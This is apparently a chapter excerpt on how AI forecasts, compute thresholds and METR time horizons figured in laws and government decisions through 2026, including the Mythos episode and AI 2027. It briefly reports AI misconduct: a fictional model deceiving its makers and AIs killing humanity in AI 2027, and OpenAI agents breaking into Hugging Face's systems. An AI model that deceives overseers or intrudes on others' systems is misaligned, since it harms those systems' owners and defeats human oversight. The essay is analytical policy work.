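Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning legislative offices to receive a forecast probability of catastrophe, a recommendation for a specific bill, both, or neither. They could then track which members sponsored the bill over the following year. If members given both sponsored it no more often than those given only the recommendation, the forecast would have had no added effect on sponsorship.

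## AI measurements and thresholds in law and government

Since 2023, governments have written several numerical measures of AI into legal texts, but almost none are probabilities. The most common is a compute threshold, which imposes a legal duty on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such a threshold is an implicit forecast of capability, because it makes sense only if models trained with more computation are likely to be capable of more harm.

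### Where the compute thresholds came from

Regulators count training computation in operations, roughly the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. For language models, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) that are active for each token, or fragment of text, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A developer can do this sum before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

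President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to give the government information, including safety test results, about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

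Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had given 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. The exact match is some evidence that the paper influenced the order. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so officials who wanted to exempt every existing model could have chosen 10^26 without the paper, simply because it was the next power of ten. They probably did want that exemption, since the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than those already released.

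The European Union chose a figure ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission said at the time that this would cover the most advanced existing models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so negotiators who wanted to include it needed an outside estimate such as Epoch AI's. The *Powerful Predictions* survey suggested that Epoch AI's research might have informed the threshold. If it did, it more likely affected where the EU set the threshold than whether it had one.

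Both figures were therefore set by reference to the models of 2023. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

### How growth changes what a threshold covers

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers use more computation. Suppose that ten developers each train one model a year. In the first year, the largest model takes 2 × 10^25 operations, and each of the others takes half as much as the next larger one. Every developer then quadruples its computation each year, which is the lower of the two growth rates that Sarma and colleagues gave for leading models.

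| Year | Operations for the largest model | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models above a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

In this hypothetical example, the European threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered 16 models after four years, and the American threshold of 10^26 would have covered 6. A threshold defined relative to the largest model would cover four new models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found the same pattern with real data. It forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the operations used to train the largest model would cover about 15 new models a year.

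Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a capable model can fall below a legal threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came close to the leading American models on many tests with only a third of the computation at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself, and a company above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the Commission or the company has to make its case first.

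### The state laws

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but states have written its threshold into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

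California's legislation suggests that officials copied the 10^26 threshold from one text to the next. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which used that threshold, partly because the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, with the same threshold. The new law imposed much lighter duties, which probably mattered more to him than where the threshold lay. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

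SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law sets a minimum for the loss, L, in the decision threshold but no value for the probability, p, so a company can comply without stating a percentage.

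### Rules that require a forecast

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring AI companies to forecast. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and other people's forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. They must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, although they may do this in words rather than numbers.

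The company both defines the tiers and predicts when it will reach them, so it can set both to suit itself. The code also ties safety measures to reaching a tier, not to the predicted date. A company that expects to reach a tier in six months has more reason to prepare than one that expects to take three years, but both must have the same protections in place when they reach it. The Commission's AI Office could still find the forecasts useful, because it can later compare them with what happened and build the kind of track record that most AI forecasters lack.

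In the US defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must analyse how advanced AI is forecast to develop, including technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to say whether its forecasts will change any decision.

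Britain's National Security Risk Assessment routinely requires forecasts of many dangers, but its rules can exclude the ones that worry AI forecasters most. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or roughly 1,000 times the minimum likelihood. But the two-year limit would exclude a forecast of no danger for five years and a 50% chance of catastrophe after that.

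Even a forecast that policymakers use can mislead them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread it. Mengesha and colleagues would rather have governments list the capabilities they need across many different crises. Their pilot covers only 13 of the 65 capabilities they identified.

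The most ambitious American AI bill of 2026, the Great American AI Act, is still a discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill would adopt transparency rules like California's and New York's, and make developers of the most advanced models hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. The draft did not yet force companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition.

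The table sets these texts beside Trump's executive order of June 2026, which followed a new AI model that alarmed his administration.

| Text | Main number | Required forecast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None with a date or probability | In force |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers set by each company | When the company will exceed its highest tier so far | Voluntary |
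| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Assessment of catastrophic risk, with no probability required | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None with a date or probability | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | None | Path of advanced AI, by a Pentagon committee | In force, report due January 2027 |
| US order, June 2026 | 30 days of early access | None | In force, participation voluntary |
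| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for a federal testing centre | Auditors' judgment of catastrophic risk | Draft |

### Time horizons in official reports

Computation says little about what a model can do, so official reports have increasingly used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, ran each model on the same tasks several times, and fitted a curve to the results:

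P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a five-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, though an official might assume that it can do five hours of work reliably. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long, which would be one hour for this model. This implies a slope (β) of about 0.86 for the logistic curve relating success to the log of task length. On that curve, the model would reach a 95% success rate only on tasks of about ten minutes.

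The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel of scientists writes for governments, used the stricter measure. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute applies the same idea to hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 the institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Both bodies cite time horizons, but none of the laws described above uses one as a trigger.

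The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but it has few that take people days. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. That equals two years of progress if horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues first estimated, or about 15 months at the British institute's faster rate.

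By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The best-known measure of AI progress had reached its limit just as this model was changing White House policy.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected firms, so that they could repair important software before other developers released similar models.

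Officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that a White House briefing on the latest models helped alarm Vice President JD Vance. On an April call with the heads of the largest AI companies, he said such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Reuters, 2026) cites a CNBC report that places a call with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a week before the release. The two accounts name many of the same participants, so they probably describe the same call. If so, Vance was reacting to private information rather than to publicity about the model.

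On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) says they wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and possible later models like it. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system. The meeting matters because the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

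By early May the White House was considering an executive order on AI. The options included a formal government review, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but some officials wanted the government to see new models before release without being able to block them. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, went further, saying publicly that models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", Bloomberg reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

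Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken to him in the previous day. One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Semafor reports that the three men persuaded the White House to drop the order, though Musk denied responsibility.

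Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving it alongside Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had also told the administration that it could not postpone an order forever, because their models would keep getting more powerful. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

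### What the order contains

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), drops the compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" by testing their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

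Testing a model's abilities directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it can miss a small but dangerous model. But the tests and the threshold are classified, so outsiders can't check them as they can check a count of operations. The administration also decided not to publish the framework that explains how companies take part. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies were still reviewing a draft on 4 August, three days after the order's deadline.

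On 12 June, within two weeks of the order's signing, the Commerce Department used a separate, compulsory power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling them for every customer. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The models returned after the company and the government worked on their security. This time officials were responding to a reported flaw in particular products, and they acted much faster than they had on the executive order.

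### Whether the demonstration changed the policy

The best evidence that Mythos mattered is that some officials changed their position. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vance had warned against excessive regulation, and the administration had repealed Biden's requirement that companies share their test results. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Forecasts of dangerous AI, including the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had been available for at least a year without leading to a similar order.

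Foreign regulators reacted in the same week. Bloomberg reports that the Bank of Canada met Canada's large banks about Mythos on 10 April and that the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. The model itself, or at least Anthropic's description of it, probably caused financial regulators' alarm, since American party politics can't explain those meetings.

The executive order is harder to attribute. One of two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said a security framework for models used by government was under development before Mythos appeared. Voluntary federal testing had also existed for several years, as Reuters notes in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, so the order extended a practice companies already accepted. Officials also had their own reasons to want early access. The White House was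 looking for a way to let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban, and Transformer mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using it for offensive cyber operations.

Personnel may have mattered too. Sacks, who had led the hands-off policy, stepped down in late March, according to Fortune (2026), just before the policy began to change. His departure cannot be the whole explanation, because he still had enough influence to help stop the order in May. The advocates of testing, whom he opposed, had strong support from Bessent, whose department had consulted the banks while drafting the order. Wohlstetter's team had similar support from one powerful part of the Air Force, the organisation it needed to persuade. Public hostility to AI was also growing, including among Republicans, which made it politically riskier for Trump to do nothing.

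All of these could have contributed, but Mythos is the most likely explanation for the timing. Without it, the White House might well have issued some testing rules for its own purchases later in the year. It is much less likely that the Treasury Secretary and the Vice President would have taken up the subject in April.

Officials were acting on both a demonstration and a forecast, so the episode is weaker evidence that demonstrations work where forecasts fail. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos from the public, which limited the model's immediate danger. Sacks made this point on his podcast, and The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* quotes him as saying that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist". The counterargument was a forecast that other models would soon be similarly capable and that their developers might be less careful, as Semafor's *White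 House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) explains. Within weeks, OpenAI previewed a model with similar abilities, which supported the forecast about capabilities.

This forecast differed from most estimates of AI catastrophe in several ways that could have made it more persuasive. It covered months instead of years, it would come true if competitors only repeated what one company had already done, and it concerned a familiar kind of harm. The Treasury and the banks also knew to respond by finding and repairing the weaknesses. Any of these differences could have mattered as much as the demonstration.

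No published account of the decision mentions a probability of attack or an expected loss. Officials are known to have argued over only one number, the length of the review, and they seem to have settled it by bargaining. WIRED reports that Trump approved 30 days because he thought enough of the industry would accept it. There is no sign that anyone estimated how long it takes to find and fix the weaknesses that a new model exposes, though that estimate would have been more relevant.

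Waiting for a demonstration also causes delay. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, said that Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the government knew of it. The order would not necessarily prevent a repeat, because its 30-day period ends when a model is released to outside partners. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the government had any access to it.

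## AI timelines and catastrophe estimates put before officials

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an AI catastrophe, about a year before the Mythos briefing alarmed him, but the forecast had no visible effect on his policy. It was one of many that researchers and company employees put before governments from 2023 onwards, through open letters, a commissioned report, private briefings and fiction. Some of them also took government jobs.

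### The 2023 warnings and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading companies did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability or date, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

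Eight days later the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Sunak was already paying attention to AI and its risks before the statement, so the timing alone does not show that the statement prompted the summit. His government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. On 24 May he had met the heads of the same three companies, and his office afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Sunak was also looking for an international role for Britain after Brexit, which gave him another reason to host a summit.

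At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute for testing models, and the governments commissioned the report that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The warnings probably influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold one. Without them, Sunak might well have held a meeting about jobs or investment. He evidently didn't need a high probability of catastrophe to act, since he said shortly beforehand that people need not lose sleep over extreme risks. Even a low probability can justify a testing institute that costs £100 million.

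Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that the resulting report was about new funding and contained little on safeguards. It was published in 2024 and recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public learned why Congress needed to act. However, they had objected to closed meetings from the start, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

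### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, the US State Department gave Gladstone AI, a four-person company, a $250,000 contract to assess the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. Its report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, became public in March 2024 and warned that in the worst case AI could threaten humanity with extinction.

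Gladstone also asked technical staff at leading laboratories for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone cautioned that they were informal and probably biased. A year without such an incident does little to refute even the highest estimate, which implied an 80% chance that none would occur.

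Under the recommendations, Congress would create a new agency, forbid companies from training models above a set amount of computation, and consider making it a crime to publish the inner workings of powerful models. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computation. Congress adopted none of these measures.

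Gladstone's report had an official sponsor, as the Base Study did, but this sponsor could not carry out the report's advice. The Air Force could change its own bases, whereas the State Department bureau that paid Gladstone works on arms control and nonproliferation and had no power to create an agency or license AI companies. The department also printed a disclaimer that the report did not represent its views. President Joe Biden had already signed his executive order on AI by the time Gladstone delivered the report, so the obvious chance to adopt a milder version of the plan had passed.

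### How analysts got inside government

RAND had more success by helping officials write that order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the drafting, particularly in the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. This is better evidence of influence than a similarity between a paper and a law, because it shows analysts working with officials as they chose the text. But President Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so the influence on federal policy was short-lived.

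RAND's funding made its role controversial. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-making organisation that has long treated AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns. Most of the money it spends comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Air Force had once paid for most of RAND's work, but it was also the customer for the advice, whereas Open Philanthropy was a private donor paying for advice to the government.

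Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico described these fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. The critics also suspected that licences for advanced models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

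Horizon replied that it didn't direct its fellows' work and that the host offices chose them. Its defenders can add that Congress badly needs the help. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice, and a legislator without a specialist on staff has to rely on lobbyists. Politico found in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were also supporting AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

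The claim that Horizon supplied scarce expertise and the charge that donors bought influence can both be true. A donor who chooses which specialists to train can change the advice Congress receives without telling any fellow what to say. But hosting a fellow doesn't show that a senator voted differently. A better test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. It would have to track positions on specific bills, since an office that asks for an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI.

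The new government institutes recruited from the same circles. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, had worked at OpenAI and had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. These people could decide which dangerous abilities to test for without persuading a minister to accept a catastrophe probability, and the results reached ministers as the government's own measurements. This is probably the most durable route to influence, but it is hard for outsiders to see.

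Other employees left the laboratories to speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The estimate drew attention but had little other effect, and his next forecast took the form of a story.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models. By early 2027 OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any person, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals signs that the company's newest model is deceiving its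 makers, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down.

The story then has two endings. In one, the committee fears China too much to stop the work, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows the work, and the company rebuilds its models so that people can monitor them. Humanity survives, although a very small group ends up with enormous power.

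The group behind *AI 2027* had credentials that might impress an official. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander mentions that Eli Lifland ranked first on RAND's forecasting platform and that Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, which advised politicians of both parties. The group supported its story with separate papers on computation, timelines and security.

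They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the President, the head of an AI company, the Chinese leadership or the AI systems themselves. An organiser describes the situation, the players say what they would do, and the organiser works out the consequences and moves the scenario forward in time. Players must choose a measure and face opponents who respond to it, whereas an official who hears a probability of 10% can leave that choice to someone else. Andrew Marshall preferred war games to RAND's other methods for a similar reason.

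An important limitation of exercises as evidence is that the organiser usually decides how fast AI advances. Players can find out what they would do if the forecast were right, but not whether it is right. Their advice is also likely to depend on how much time they think they have, as in the 2024 policy exercises, so the organiser's choice of timeline may determine much of the advice.

A detailed story has a similar weakness. If it depends on ten events in a row and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Yet readers often find a story more convincing as it gains detail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that *AI 2027* was only one of many possible futures, but readers may remember the plot without that caveat.

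A story can reach people who would never read a technical report. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. The AI Futures Project reported in a post that almost a million people visited the website for its *AI 2027* scenario within a few weeks, and that team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in May (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025).

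Later that month, Vance told Douthat in another interview that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A critical essay, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, quoted this answer as proof that the scenario had "failed completely" to make him take a pause seriously. The essay partly blamed the story, saying that its thriller material about an arms race with China overwhelms its argument about safety.

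That reading is plausible, but Vance had warned against excessive regulation in Paris two months before the scenario appeared, so he may have found in it what he already believed. His objection also didn't depend on the probability of catastrophe. If China continues while the United States stops, a pause removes less of the risk (a lower r in the threshold formula) and has greater drawbacks (a higher C). Vance could have accepted Kokotajlo's 70% estimate and still rejected the pause. To change his mind, the forecasters needed a convincing account of how to stop both countries.

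Vance's answer to a journalist shows that the forecast got his attention, which few forecasts do. But there is no sign that it led him to pursue a pause in AI development, and the administration kept regulation light for another year.

### What revision costs a forecaster

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The group then published a new model that put fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about rapid AI progress, had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out, and he now wrote that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry about the change.

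That overstates the scenario's influence, since the White House hadn't adopted the policies the scenario was meant to support. Krishnan's complaint still mattered, because he was one of the few officials who could use a forecast. His anger also suggests that he had taken the date seriously, or at least expected others to.

The date in the scenario's title had always been misleading. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo replied that 2027 had been a central estimate when the scenario came out, never a certainty. A more exact note in the scenario described the story as close to the single most likely case and put the median forecast somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give superhuman programming a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% after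 that. The most likely year would be 2027, but it would have an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median would be 2030.

Good forecasters have to revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. The best participants in IARPA's tournaments did this, and the scoring rewarded them for it. A revision may hurt an official who has repeated the original date in public more than it hurts the forecaster, because it looks like a mistake in the official's judgment. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* treated a change in the forecasters' estimate as the postponement of doomsday itself.

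In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their forecast dates earlier again. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cited time horizons that were doubling every four to four and a half months. Anyone who had dropped the subject because of the previous, later dates would have seen them revised within about four months. Two reversals in six months can be a normal result of wide uncertainty and fast-arriving data, but an impatient official may see them as proof that the forecasters know nothing. Only a long record of forecasts could show which explanation is right.

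How much a revised forecast should matter depends on the decision. A change from 2027 to the early 2030s would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to stop all AI training next month. It should matter much less to one deciding whether to train inspectors, which takes years and would be more likely to finish in time under the later date. When forecasters tie a whole programme of policies to one year, they encourage officials to discard the programme when the year changes.

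The date in the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a policy target, so faster or slower progress cannot refute it as it could refute a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, were proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. *AI 2040* therefore gives officials a measure to adopt, which a catastrophe probability does not. On a later Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

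### The warnings of September 2026

Congress had paid little attention to catastrophic AI risk before it learned of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the estimate above 10% that his colleague Evan Hubinger published in support. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until that week many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. The warnings came after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July and more than 1,300 computer scientists then called on the industry to slow down.

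Lawmakers reacted quickly. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of them promoting proposals. On 9 September Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on the risks, and Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress that month. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency".

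Representative Anna Paulina Luna appealed to House Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session, but he said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had only one more week of work before it left for the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

When a reporter asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," but said he was worried about losing to China. Four days later he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry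 for stirring up fear.

Sanger and Volz compare this with the "1 percent doctrine" associated with Dick Cheney, who was Vice President during the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney held that the government must act on even a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. His doctrine amounts to a decision threshold of 1% or less, and Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times as high, so an administration that accepted both would have acted at once. But the doctrine followed attacks that had killed almost 3,000 people, and it concerned an enemy the government already wanted to fight. Heeding the AI warnings would have meant restraining companies that the government was counting on to beat China.

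Officials who took the risk more seriously had reason to keep quiet. Michael Garcia, a former policy official at the federal cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz, "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president." He had seen technology executives call Trump about a possible policy, which officials then changed or dropped. Such officials might fully accept a forecaster's estimate and still not act on it.

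### The numbers and the Hugging Face attack

The dates and the sponsors' own explanations suggest that the researchers were not the main cause of what Congress proposed after the events of that week.

| Action in 2026 | Date | Evidence about its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, on audits of AI developers | July | The same lead sponsors had published a similar draft in June, before the attack |
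| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Came after the attack and several weeks before the researchers' warnings |
| Plan to ban superintelligence | 3 September | Announced several days before the warnings |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Sponsors cited the attack |
| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | About 9 September | Concerned the attack |
| Luna's request for a special session | 9 September | Came within days of the warnings |

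The timing of the Stop Rogue AI Act is a misleading guide to what prompted it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill at the height of the reaction to the warnings, but WLRN reports that they gave the Hugging Face attack as their example. The bill would have a federal standards body develop ways to identify and monitor AI agents, which someone worried mainly about a 10% chance of extinction would be unlikely to propose.

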